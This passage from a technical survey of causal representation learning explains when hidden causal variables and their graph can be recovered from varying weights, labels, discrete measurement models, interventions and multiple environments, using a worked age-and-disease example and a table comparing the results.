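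where the causal weights $\lambda_{ji}$, the noise means $\beta_{i1}$ and the noise variances $\beta_{i2}$ all depend on $u$. The mixing function may be nonlinear but must not depend on $u$.

In the two-variable example, let the effect of age on disease be $\lambda(u)$ instead of 2. Absorbing the arrow now requires the mixing

$$x_1 = (1 + \lambda(u))\,e_1 + e_2, \qquad x_2 = \lambda(u)\,e_1 + e_2,$$

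which changes from one hospital to the next. Since the mixing function is supposed to be the same everywhere, the model excludes this solution.

The theorem requires $2n + 1$ contexts with sufficiently different noise distributions. It also requires $k + 1$ contexts in which the joint distribution of the latents differs enough, where $k$ here is the number of parameters of that distribution. Two latents joined by an arrow have two means, two variances and one covariance, so the second condition requires six contexts. For ten latents in a fully connected graph, it requires 66.

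Every causal weight must also be zero at a reference value of $u$. Liu and colleagues concede that this is the one assumption they can't call weak or natural. They need it because the mixing can otherwise absorb any constant part of a weight. If all the conditions hold, the latents can be recovered up to order, shift and linear scale. The causal graph can be recovered up to Markov equivalence, so graphs that imply the same conditional independences remain indistinguishable. If the mechanisms also change independently of one another, the whole graph can be recovered.

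Can a user tell which hospital, if any, is one where age has no effect on disease? Pick any hospital, call its weight $\lambda_0$, and define $z_2' = z_2 - \lambda_0 z_1$. Then

$$z_2' = (\lambda(u) - \lambda_0)\,z_1 + e_2, \qquad x_1 = (1 + \lambda_0)\,z_1 + z_2', \qquad x_2 = \lambda_0 z_1 + z_2'.$$

The mixing is the same at every hospital, the data are unchanged, and the new weight is zero at the chosen hospital. So for any hospital the user chooses, some model fits the data perfectly and satisfies the assumption. The data determine how the effect differs between hospitals but not its level, so the reference condition has to come from outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest cell-imaging experiments in which a compound is known to block an interaction between two proteins, which seems reasonable. The assumption seems less plausible for hospitals, because ageing probably affects dementia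 at all of them.

When only some weights vary, some latents can still be recovered. These are the latents with no parents and those whose incoming weights all meet the condition, even if their parents cannot be recovered. A latent with a fixed incoming weight cannot be recovered. Liu and colleagues confirmed this pattern on a simulated chain of four latents by fixing one weight at a time.

Their method, SuaVE, is a VAE with this causal model as its prior. With two simulated latents it reached a mean correlation of about 0.96, and iVAE did clearly worse. But the simulated weights lay between 0.1 and 2, so none was zero. Liu and colleagues also switched off the penalty for non-zero reference weights after finding that it made little difference. By the argument above, the likelihood is then the same whether the model recovers $z_2$ or, say, $z_2 - 0.3z_1$. The score may be high partly because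 mixing a little of one latent into another lowers the correlation only slightly. With uniform, Laplace or gamma noise instead of Gaussian noise, the score in a comparable test fell from 0.95 to about 0.83.

The test on real measurements is also weaker than it first looks. Liu and colleagues took brain-imaging signals from six regions around one person's hippocampus on 84 days, and treated each day as a context. They then passed the signals through a random nonlinear function and tried to recover them, so the mixing was artificial. Ignoring the direction of arrows, the learned graph had an average structural Hamming distance of 5.0 from the known anatomical connections, compared with 9 for a fully connected graph. Six regions form 15 pairs, so a distance of 9 means the reference contains six connections, and a graph with no connections would have scored 6.

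### Labels for the concepts

Labels determine the meaning of the latents much more directly. *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each training image comes with a label $u_i$ for every concept of interest. One of its test sets shows a pendulum, a light and a shadow, with labels for the pendulum's angle, the light's angle, and the shadow's position and length. The model has to learn how the two angles affect the shadow.

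The encoder takes the image and its labels and outputs independent noise terms $e$. A causal layer turns these into concepts:

$$z = A^\top z + e \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z = (I - A^\top)^{-1} e.$$

The entry $A_{ji}$ is the strength of the arrow from concept $j$ to concept $i$. In the two-variable example, $A$ has a single non-zero entry, $A_{12} = 2$, and the layer is

$$(I - A^\top)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

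Multiplying by $(e_1, e_2)$ gives $z_1 = e_1$ and $z_2 = 2e_1 + e_2$, as it should.

A masking step then computes each concept again from its parents:

$$z_i = h_i(A_i \circ z) + e_i.$$

Here $A_i$ is the column of weights into concept $i$, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, so every concept that is not a parent of $i$ becomes zero. The function $h_i$ is mildly nonlinear, which Yang and colleagues found more stable than a linear one. This step makes interventions possible. To change the pendulum's angle, the user fixes that concept before and after the mask. The change passes to the shadow, and the decoder draws the result. Fixing the shadow does not change the pendulum, because the mask carries information only from causes to effects. As written, the equation carries a change only to direct effects in one pass, so a chain of causes would need repeated passes.

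The labels also enter the training objective, in two places. The prior for concept $i$ is a Gaussian with mean $u_i$ and variance 1, which pulls each latent towards its own label. A separate label term,

$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| u - \sigma(A^\top u) \big\|^2,$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function, trains $A$ to predict each label from the labels of its parents. Yang and colleagues use it to pretrain the graph. Another penalty keeps the graph free of cycles, and one more keeps the masked reconstruction of $z$ close to $z$.

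The proof of identifiability adapts the iVAE theorem, but the prior changes only the means of Gaussian latents, and in that case iVAE can't undo a rotation. The labels rule out the rotation because the mean of each coordinate must equal a particular label, and rotated latents would have the wrong means. The prior also treats $e$ and $z$ as independent, although the causal layer computes one from the other, so it is perhaps better to think of the prior as a pair of penalties than as a description of how the data arise.

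The theorem constrains the encoder and decoder, but its equivalence relation places no condition on $A$. Passively collected labels often can't determine the direction of an arrow, just as knowing $z_1$ and $z_2$ exactly didn't determine it in the two-variable example. On a data set of celebrity faces, the learned graph over gender, smiling, open eyes and open mouth converged to the graph Yang and colleagues treat as correct. This is encouraging, but no experiment has established the causal graph of those photographs.

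Most of the alignment between latents and concepts seems to come from the labels. Yang and colleagues compared CausalVAE with a conditional VAE that also uses labels but has no causal layer. They measured the statistical dependence between each latent and its concept on a scale up to 100. On the pendulum images, CausalVAE scored 95.1 and the conditional VAE 93.8. On a second synthetic dataset, which shows water flowing from a container, the conditional VAE scored higher, at 75.5 to 72.1. Methods without labels scored between 21 and 35 on these two datasets. The causal layer mattered more for interventions. With the conditional VAE, changing the latent for an effect sometimes left the image unchanged.

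CausalVAE's variables have known meanings, as in counterfactual generation from known variables, but it learns the graph, as causal representation learning does. *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models* reports that CausalVAE fails to recover latents, but its comparison uses a version without labels, so the result isn't evidence against the method as designed. *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* (2023) presents a later supervised variant that replaces the structural layer with a normalizing flow that incorporates the causal information.

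It is easy to check on held-out labelled images whether the latents match the labels, but harder to know whether the list of labels is complete. CausalVAE has exactly one latent per labelled concept, so if the scans are labelled with age and disease but not the scanner, the model must either lose the scanner's effect or mix it into the latents for age and disease.

### Discrete causes with sparse effects

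Another approach is to drop $u$ and restrict the model itself. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, study hidden variables that take only a few values, such as whether a pupil has mastered a skill. The basic version has $K$ binary latents with a causal graph among them. A second graph, the measurement graph, shows which latents affect which observed variables. Given the latents, the observed variables must be independent of one another.

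Identifiability depends largely on this last assumption. If the observed variables are split into three groups, their joint distribution is a sum over the $2^K$ hidden states, in which each term is the probability of the state times one factor per group. Kruskal proved that, under suitable conditions, such a three-way decomposition is unique up to the order of its terms. The remaining ambiguity is therefore finite, whereas continuous latents can be transformed and mixed in infinitely many ways.

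With two binary latents there are four hidden states and $4! = 24$ ways to relabel them. Most of these scramble the latents, for instance by exchanging "both skills" with "first skill only". The measurement graph rules those out and leaves eight, which rename the latents or swap their on and off values. Zhang and colleagues also assume that each observed variable responds most strongly when all its hidden causes are on. This rules out the swaps and leaves two relabelings, which differ only in which latent is called the first.

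The measurement graph has to satisfy two conditions. First, there must be two disjoint sets of $K$ observed variables, each of which can be matched one-to-one with the latents so that every latent affects its match, and every latent must also affect at least one observed variable outside both sets. Second, the set of observed variables that one latent affects must not contain the set that another affects. Every combination of latent values must also have positive probability, and the latent graph must account for all the conditional independences among the latents. Under these conditions, and some regularity conditions on the response distributions, the model is identifiable without interventions, contexts or labels, except for a set of parameter values of measure zero. The latents are recovered up to their order and the causal graph up to Markov equivalence.

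Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample with four latents and twelve observed variables, in which everything that one latent affects is also affected by another. For the brain scans, suppose one latent means "elderly" and another means "has dementia", and every scan feature that dementia alters also changes with age. We can then redefine the second latent to mean dementia among the elderly and the absence of dementia among the young. Each feature still depends on the same latents as before, and the new model can fit equally well.

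Their estimation method fits the measurement model, draws artificial samples of the latents from the fitted distribution, and then runs a standard graph search on those samples. The number of artificial samples must not grow too fast relative to the number of real samples, or small estimation errors could produce false causal relations in the graph.

In simulations with five latents in a chain and continuous observations, the method made 0.38 errors on average with 1,000 samples and none with 10,000, counting both graphs together. An earlier method based on clustering made more than 20. With 13 latents, a combined graph of 81 arrows and 7,000 samples, the method made about 14 errors on binary observations, compared with one on continuous observations. These simulations satisfied stricter conditions than the main theorem requires.

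Zhang and colleagues also analysed the response times of 620 American pupils on 29 items of an international mathematics test. The test's designers had recorded which of seven skills each item measures, so the method only had to learn the relations among the skills. It found a path from knowing to applying to reasoning, which seems plausible, but there is no ground-truth graph to compare it with.

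In a final experiment, the method recovered the true graph over four latents from 10,000 synthetic images of balls on a seesaw, each reduced to 256 black or white cells. The data did not fully meet the theory's assumptions. The fourth ball is never visible while the seesaw is down, so some combinations of latent values have probability zero. The positions of the balls also vary slightly, which makes neighbouring cells dependent even when the latents are fixed. However, the images were far simpler than scans.

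A user can check more of the assumptions here than with varying causal weights. The fitted measurement graph shows whether one latent affects every observed variable that another does, and if observed variables remain correlated within a hidden state, that would be evidence against the independence assumption. But both checks rely on the fitted model, and the user must supply the number of latents. Users also have to rely mostly on subject knowledge to decide whether the causes are discrete. Educational testing commonly treats mastery of a skill as discrete, which is a simplification, whereas age would have to be cut into bands.

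Other methods that use a single observational distribution also restrict the model. Zhang and colleagues mention some that need anchor features, which are observed variables that depend on only one latent, and others that assume the latents follow a mixture of Gaussians. They consider their own conditions often milder, though conditional independence of the measurements is a strong assumption for the raw pixels of a scan.

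## Recovery from interventions

A researcher who can run experiments needs neither labels for the hidden variables nor a hospital where age has no effect on disease. Experimental and passive data share the same mixing function, and if an experiment changes only one causal mechanism, nearly everything else cancels when we compare the two environments. Let $p^0$ be the density of the passively collected data, and $p^k$ the density in an environment where the mechanism of $z_i$ has changed. Then

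$$\log p^k(x) - \log p^0(x) = \log \tilde p(z_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - \log p(z_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i),$$

where the tilde marks the new mechanism. The mixing function drops out, as it did in the argument for iVAE, and so do the mechanisms of all the other latents. One can estimate the left side from data, at least in principle, and the right side depends only on $z_i$ and its parents. Most of the methods below exploit this equation in one form or another.

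The comparison is between populations, so it doesn't require observing the same case before and after the intervention. Such paired observations are often impossible to get. In *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023) point out that sequencing a cell's RNA often destroys the cell, so it can be measured under only one condition.

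### Completing the two-variable example

The linear method of Squires and colleagues needs only covariance matrices. For Gaussian data with mean zero, the log-density is $-\tfrac12 x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$ plus a constant, so comparing log-densities means subtracting precision matrices. In the two-variable example, the precision matrix of the passive data is a sum of two terms, one for each noise variable:

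$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -7 \\ -7 & 10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -6 \\ -6 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The observer sees only the total, and many other pairs of matrices have the same sum.

Suppose an experiment reduces the variance of $e_1$ to 1/4, for instance by recruiting patients of similar age. The noise term for age now counts four times as much, and the precision matrix changes by

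$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & -10 \\ -10 & 13 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -7 \\ -7 & 10 \end{pmatrix} = 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank one, since both rows are multiples of $(1, -1)$. The experiment therefore acted on $x_1 - x_2$, which is $z_1$.

A further experiment makes a perfect intervention on $z_2$, replacing it with fresh noise of variance 1. The precision matrix is now $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$, and the change from the passive data has rank two. Squires and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the change has rank one when the target has no parents and rank two otherwise. The new target must therefore have a parent, and $z_1$ is the only candidate, so the arrow runs from $z_1$ to $z_2$. The passive data did not determine this direction.

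To find $z_2$ itself, the observer removes the part of the precision matrix that belongs to $z_1$. The variance of $x_1 - x_2$ in this environment is 1, so that part is the matrix with rows $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The remaining direction is $(0, 1)$, so $z_2 = x_2$. The effect of age on disease is the slope from regressing $x_2$ on $x_1 - x_2$ in the passive data. The covariance of $x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ is $7 - 5 = 2$, and the variance of $x_1 - x_2$ is 1, so the effect is 2.

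With more latents, the algorithm repeats these steps from causes to effects. It finds an environment whose precision change has rank one, records the direction, projects that direction out of all the other changes, and searches the remainders for one of rank one. Matrices estimated from finite data never have rank exactly one, so Squires and colleagues treat a matrix as rank one when its largest singular value accounts for at least 99% of its "spectral energy".

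Both experiments were necessary, because with only the one on age, a model whose latents are the independent variables $e_1$ and $e_2$ would fit both environments perfectly. Squires and colleagues generalise this to any number of latents. If each experiment changes a single latent, one perfect intervention per latent is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (2024) reach the same count in *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* using statistics beyond the covariance, such as skewness, which also allow more latents than observed variables.

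### Imperfect experiments

If the intervention on disease is soft instead of perfect, and only shrinks the variance of $e_2$ to 1/4, the precision matrix changes by $3\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -6 \\ -6 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$, which has rank one and direction $(-2, 3)$. The observer would find $-2x_1 + 3x_2$, which is the noise $e_2$ and not the disease, and would conclude that the data have two unrelated causes. Squires and colleagues assume that such interventions do not occur. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues call them pure noise interventions in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, and prove that if every intervention is of this type, every causal graph is compatible with the data.

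A drug that weakens the effect of age on disease from 2 to 1 causes a subtler problem. The precision matrix under the drug has rows $(2, -3)$ and $(-3, 5)$, and the change from the passive data has rank two, so the observer correctly infers that the target has a parent. But subtracting the part that belongs to $z_1$ leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -3 \\ -3 & 5 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

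whose direction is $(-1, 2)$. An algorithm that assumes perfect interventions would therefore return $-x_1 + 2x_2$, which is $z_2 - z_1$, the disease minus the patient's age.

The mistake is undetectable from these data because the effect of age on $z_2 - z_1$ is 1 without the drug and 0 with it, as it would be under a perfect intervention on that variable. A second drug of a different strength could expose the error, because the two drugs would lead to different latents, whereas two perfect interventions on the same variable must lead to the same one. With only one experiment per latent, the claim that the intervention was perfect has to come from knowledge of the experiment.

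Checking that an experiment changed only one latent is easier, because the change in the precision matrix then has rank at most two. Squires and colleagues provide a statistical test based on this. For soft interventions, except those that change only the noise, they guarantee recovery of only the transitive closure of the graph, in which every variable has an arrow to each of its descendants. The observer learns which latents are upstream of which, but not which effects are direct.

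### Polynomial mixing

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, extend recovery to polynomial mixing by using do-interventions, which hold a latent at a constant. They train an autoencoder whose decoder is a polynomial of the same degree as the true mixing function. This restriction alone determines the latents up to an affine map, $\hat z = Az + c$. For example, suppose there is a single latent $z$, and the true mixing function and the learned decoder are both quadratic. If they produce the same data, then the learned latent $\hat z$ and its square must both be polynomials in $z$ of degree at most two. If $\hat z$ were quadratic in $z$, then $\hat z^2$ would have degree four, so $\hat z$ must be linear in $z$.

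The do-intervention then separates the target from the other latents. Training requires one encoder coordinate to be constant on all the data from that intervention. This coordinate is a linear combination of the true latents, so it would vary if it put weight on any latent that still varies. It can therefore depend only on the latent that the intervention fixes. In the two-variable example, holding $z_2$ at zero makes $x_2$ constant while $x_1$ still varies, so the constraint selects $x_2$.

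One do-intervention per latent recovers all the latents up to order, shift and scale. The proof makes no assumption about their distribution and allows cycles among them, but it requires the other latents to vary in every direction during each intervention. If older patients always went to the newer scanner while the disease was held fixed, some combination of age and scanner would also be constant, and the proof would fail.

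The data must also have many dimensions, because every polynomial term needs its own independent effect on the observations. Ten latents and a cubic decoder require at least 286 observed variables, unless the polynomial is sparse. Images have enough dimensions, but image formation isn't polynomial. For general smooth mixing functions, Ahuja and colleagues obtain only approximate recovery, which requires many do-interventions on each latent, at different values.

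### Training a classifier to find the latents

Buchholz and colleagues keep the linear Gaussian causal model of the two-variable example but allow any smooth, injective mixing function. The difference in log-density is still a quadratic function of the latents, with a matrix of rank one or two. But the latents are an unknown nonlinear function of $x$, so the observer can't get the matrix from a covariance. The proof instead uses the shapes of the surfaces in data space where the difference is constant. These shapes determine the mixing function up to a linear map, and the argument of Squires and colleagues then applies.

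The theorem requires at least one perfect intervention on every latent. The researcher must know which data set was collected without intervention, but not which latent each intervention targets. The latents and the graph are then identifiable up to the order and linear scale of the latents. If the interventions are soft and none is a pure noise intervention, the data again determine only which latents are upstream of which.

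Do-interventions, which make recovery easy with polynomial mixing, must be excluded here because they confine the data to a lower-dimensional slice of the latent space, leaving no density to compare with that of the passive data. Buchholz and colleagues also show that the theorem fails if the noise distribution is unrestricted, so allowing a flexible mixing function requires strict assumptions about the causal model.

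Their training method uses contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish data from different sources. The procedure has four steps.

1. An encoder $h$ maps each observation to $d$ numbers, the candidate latents. To simplify the notation, suppose that experiment $i$ intervenes on latent $i$.

2. For each experiment, the network computes
$$g_i(x) = \alpha_i - \beta_i\, h_i(x)^2 + \gamma_i\, h_i(x) + \langle w_i, h(x)\rangle^2.$$
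The terms with $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ describe the new distribution of latent $i$, which no longer depends on its parents. The last term removes the old mechanism, and the vector $w_i$ holds the coefficients of the old structural equation.

3. A logistic function turns $g_i(x)$ into the probability that $x$ came from experiment $i$ and not from the passive data. Training on equal shares of both adjusts the encoder and all the coefficients to lower the usual classification loss, the cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}^{(i)}_{\mathrm{CE}}$.

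4. The total loss adds these terms over all experiments, together with two penalties on the matrix $W$ whose rows are the $w_i$:
$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \mathcal{L}^{(i)}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \tau_1\big[\operatorname{tr}\exp(W_0 \circ W_0) - d\,\big] + \tau_2 \|W_0\|_1.$$

Here $W_0$ is $W$ with zeros on its diagonal, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The trace measures the total weight of closed loops in the graph, so the bracket is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. The last penalty favours graphs with few arrows.

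The method works because the best possible classifier has to output the true difference in log-density. For the perfect intervention on disease in the two-variable example, that difference is

$$\text{const} - \tfrac12 z_2^2 + \tfrac12 (z_2 - 2z_1)^2,$$

so the network can match it with $h = z$, $\beta_2 = \tfrac12$, $\gamma_2 = 0$ and $w_2 = (-2, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The causal effect of age appears directly in $w_2$.

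The guarantee applies only if the learned latents are Gaussian, and no term in the loss enforces this. The method also trains no decoder, so it can find the latents in an image but can't generate new images. In simulations with ten latents, 100 observed variables and 10,000 samples per environment, it reached an MCC of 0.98 and made 1.6 errors in the graph on average, while an ordinary VAE had an MCC of 0.62.

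Those simulated interventions changed the mean of each target as well as its variance. Without a change in mean, the latents are still identifiable in theory, but training often fails to find the best solution. In a linear test taken from Squires and colleagues, where the interventions changed no means, the version with a nonlinear encoder failed to recover the latents. On the same test, with 50,000 samples per environment, their original algorithm had an $R^2$ of 1.00 but an MCC of only 0.83, which means its latents were still partly mixed.

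### No restriction on the causal model or the mixing

In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) drop both the linear causal model and the restrictions on the mixing function beyond smoothness and invertibility. In exchange, they ask for two different perfect interventions on each latent. Comparing those two environments with each other, instead of with the passive data, gives

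$$\log p^k(x) - \log p^{k'}(x) = \log \tilde p(z_i) - \log \tilde{\tilde p}(z_i).$$

Both interventions cut $z_i$ off from its parents, so the right side depends only on $z_i$. In any other model that fits the data, the same quantity must depend on a single latent, say $\hat z_j$, so changing that model's other latents leaves the left side unchanged. If the right side is strictly increasing or decreasing in $z_i$, these changes must leave $z_i$ unchanged too, so $z_i$ is a function of $\hat z_j$ alone. Two Gaussian interventions with the same variance and different means satisfy this condition.

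The latents and their graph can be recovered, up to the order of the latents and a nonlinear rescaling of each. This requires the standard faithfulness assumption that influences along different causal paths don't cancel out. The researcher must also know the number of latents and which environments form a pair. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that running the same experimental setup with different settings could supply such pairs.

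The word "unknown" in the title needs some qualification. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that knowing which single-variable interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from the arbitrary numbering of the latent variables.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that two latents can be recovered from observational data and one perfect intervention on each latent. The hard part is ruling out a false model that swaps the targets of the two interventions. Such a model can fit the data only if the original and intervened mechanisms happen to match in a very particular way, and the theorem assumes that they don't.

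Although the units of each latent remain unknown, von Kügelgen and colleagues show that one measure of causal strength doesn't depend on them. This measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution and the one that results from cutting an arrow and giving the effect an independent copy of its cause. For age and disease in the two-variable example, it equals $\tfrac12 \ln 5 \approx 0.80$.

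In experiments on 50 simulated systems, each with two latents and two observed variables, a separate normalizing flow was fitted for every choice of graph and intervention targets. The correct choice usually gave held-out data the highest likelihood, and only that choice reached an MCC close to 1. Trying every combination is feasible for two latents, but the number of graphs grows very fast as latents are added.

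### Score-based methods and soft interventions

Perfect interventions are rare in biology, so several groups have asked how much they can recover from soft ones. One approach uses the score, which is the gradient of the log-density. The gradient of this section's opening equation with respect to the latents is zero except in the entries for the target and its parents, whatever the distribution. If the mixing is linear, a fixed matrix converts this sparse vector into the difference of scores that the learner can estimate from $x$. The learner therefore looks for a linear unmixing that makes the score differences as sparse as possible.

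In the two-variable example, the experiment on age changes the score by $-3(x_1 - x_2)$ times the vector $(1, -1)$. The change lies along the same direction at every observation, and this direction matches the one found from the precision matrices. The precision-matrix argument is therefore the Gaussian case of a more general argument.

Varici and colleagues developed this approach for nonlinear causal models with linear mixing. In this setting, according to the comparison by Ng and colleagues, soft interventions on single latents determine the transitive closure of the graph and recover each latent up to a mixture with its ancestors. If the causal effects are sufficiently nonlinear, the interventions determine the whole graph. A later result by Varici and colleagues covers soft interventions with several unknown targets at once, but again recovers only the transitive closure of the graph.

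Zhang, Squires and colleagues combine soft interventions with polynomial mixing. They look for linear combinations of the latents whose distribution changes in as few environments as possible. The distribution of a latent with no parents changes only when an intervention targets it, so the search finds these latents first and then works downstream.

One soft intervention per latent determines the transitive closure of the causal graph if an intervention's effect on a child can't be cancelled by adding multiples of other variables that are not downstream of the target. The two-variable example violates this condition because $z_2 - 2z_1$ equals $e_2$, whose distribution doesn't change under any intervention on age ($z_1$). If the effect is quadratic, $z_2 = z_1^2 + e_2$, the condition holds because subtracting a multiple of $z_1$ can't cancel the effect of a change in the variance of $z_1$.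 Under a stronger condition of the same kind, these interventions determine the full graph.

The latents remain mixed with their causes. If $z_1$ causes $z_2$, a model with $z_2 + z_1$ in place of $z_2$ explains the same soft interventions. Still, Zhang, Squires and colleagues prove that their model can predict the result of combining two experiments with different targets. The models that fit the separate experiments all predict the same data for the combined one, even though their latents differ. The proof assumes that each mechanism changes in the combined experiment just as it did alone, which need not be true of two drugs that interact.

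### Environments that change many things at once

Changes outside the laboratory rarely meet any of these conditions. Moving from a city hospital to a rural one can alter several mechanisms at once, and each change is likely to be soft. Ng and colleagues study this case with general smooth mixing. Any number of mechanisms may change between environments, and the researcher doesn't need to know which.

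The main theorem assumes that each latent is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. A latent $z_i$ that causes no other latent enters the joint log-density only through $-(z_i - f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i))^2 / 2\sigma_i^2$, so the second derivative with respect to $z_i$ is constant and the third derivatives that involve $z_i$ twice are zero. If a latent has nonlinear effects on other latents, these third derivatives are generally nonzero. One can therefore use them to find which latent comes last in the causal order, remove it, and repeat the argument on the rest.

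The environments must be diverse enough for all these derivatives to vary independently. The theorem's assumptions require eight environments for two latents joined by an arrow, and more than 200 for ten latents in a fully connected graph. A linear Gaussian causal model never meets the diversity condition, because its third derivatives are all zero.

If the conditions hold, the whole graph is identifiable, and each latent is recovered up to a mixture with its "surrounding parents", the parents that also directly cause all of its children. In a chain $z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3$, the middle variable has no surrounding parents, because $z_1$ doesn't directly cause $z_3$, so $z_2$ is recovered on its own. But $z_3$ has no children, so its parent $z_2$ meets the definition trivially and can be mixed into it. For the brain scans, a method could isolate age and learn that age affects disease, but could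 return a mixture of age and disease instead of disease alone.

### How many environments

Running one experiment per latent becomes difficult when there are many latents. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that, for linear models with $d$ latents, a number of environments proportional to $\log d$ can be enough, even if the targets are unknown. This is consistent with the lower bound of Squires and colleagues, which applies to experiments that each change a single latent, because Lee and colleagues let each experiment change many.

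Suppose there are 20 latents and six experiments. There are 20 ways to choose three experiments out of six, so each latent can have its own set of three in which it is held constant. No set contains another, so for any two latents, some experiment fixes the first and leaves the second free, and another does the reverse. Every latent is the target of at least one intervention, as in the theorem of Squires and colleagues. Because each experiment fixes ten latents, six experiments suffice where single-target ones would take 20.

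In each environment, the data vary only along the columns of the mixing matrix that belong to the free latents. Three experiments leave a given latent free, and every other latent is fixed in at least one of them, so the only direction of variation all three share is that latent's column. The targets can also be inferred from the data, because the number of directions a group of environments share equals the number of latents that all of them leave free. In the two-variable example, the data vary along $(1, 0)$ when $z_2$ is fixed and along $(1, 1)$ when $z_1$ is fixed, and these are the two columns of the mixing matrix.

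To find the causal arrows, Lee and colleagues use passive data from two regimes in which the noise variances differ, with a different ratio for each latent. The noise terms are then the only combinations of latents that are uncorrelated in both regimes. Non-causal methods could already find the noise terms, but here the latents are known too, so writing the noise in terms of the latents, as in $e_2 = z_2 - 2z_1$, gives the structural equations.

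The saving requires experiments that hold the intervened latents exactly constant, and mixing that is linear and free of measurement noise. If an experiment only reduced a latent's variance, or if the instrument added noise, no direction would disappear from the data. Lee and colleagues mention gene-editing experiments that perturb several genes at once as an application, but many of these only partly suppress their targets. Earlier work also used interventions on several latents under linear mixing, including *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023), which also relies on do-interventions.

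| Result | Causal model of the latents | Mixing | Environments | What can be recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Passive data and one perfect intervention per latent | Latents up to order and scale; graph |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Passive data and one soft intervention per latent, none pure noise | Transitive closure of the graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any, if the latents vary in every direction | Polynomial | Passive data and one do-intervention per latent | Latents up to order, shift and scale |
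| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear Gaussian | Smooth, injective | Passive data and one perfect intervention per latent | Latents up to order and scale; graph |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two latents | Any faithful model that meets the matching condition | Smooth, invertible | Passive data and one perfect intervention per latent | Latents up to order and nonlinear rescaling; graph |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, any known number | Any faithful model | Smooth, invertible | A known pair of different perfect interventions per latent | Latents up to order and nonlinear rescaling; graph |
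| Varici and colleagues, as compared by Ng and colleagues | Any; nonlinear for the full graph | Linear | Soft interventions on single latents | Transitive closure, or the full graph; latents mixed with ancestors or surrounding parents |
| Zhang, Squires and colleagues | Effects that linear mixing can't cancel | Polynomial | Passive data and one soft intervention per latent | Transitive closure, or the full graph under a stronger condition |
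| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear with additive Gaussian noise | Smooth, invertible | Many diverse environments of any kind | Graph; latents mixed with surrounding parents |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Linear, noiseless | About $\log d$ experiments that fix several latents each, and passive data in two noise regimes | Latents up to order and scale; graph |

### How many samples

Lee and colleagues also bound the error for a finite number of samples $n$. With well-behaved covariances, the average error in a column of the estimated mixing matrix is at most of order

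$$\sqrt{\frac{r \log(pn)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the number of observed variables and $r$ is the largest number of latents that any environment leaves free. Halving the error therefore takes roughly four times as much data. The only earlier bound they know of, by Acartürk and colleagues (2024) for single-target interventions, falls as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much.

The graph is harder to estimate than the mixing. To recover every arrow with high probability, the weakest causal effect must exceed a threshold of order $d\sqrt{\log(pn)/n}$, where $d$ is the number of latents and $n$ is the number of samples. Doubling the number of latents therefore means that detecting an effect of the same size takes about four times as many samples. The threshold also grows with the cube of the ratio between the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues of the covariance matrices, so data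 that vary much more in some directions than in others require far larger samples. The constants are unspecified, so the bounds show only how the required sample size grows.

Simulations give some idea of how many samples recovery may need. Squires and colleagues fitted their model to 10 groups of lung cancer cells with different mutations, then generated artificial data from the fitted model to see whether their algorithm could recover it. They used between 1 million and 100 million samples because the causal effects were weaker than in their other simulations. The full data set behind the fitted model contains 90,000 cells.

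## Recovery from paired observations, several views and time sequences

A camera can film a robot arm before and after it moves, which lets the learner compare two observations of the same case instead of two populations. Some latents keep their values between the two observations and others change, so a part of the representation that stays the same should describe what the observations share.

In this section, a pair is two observations of a single case. Komanduri and colleagues instead use "paired" for two data sets that come from interventions on the same variable, as in von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem for any number of latent variables.

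### Pairs with independent factors

The simplest setting comes from Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. Nature draws independent latents $z$ and a random set $S$ of latents to leave alone, then redraws the rest:

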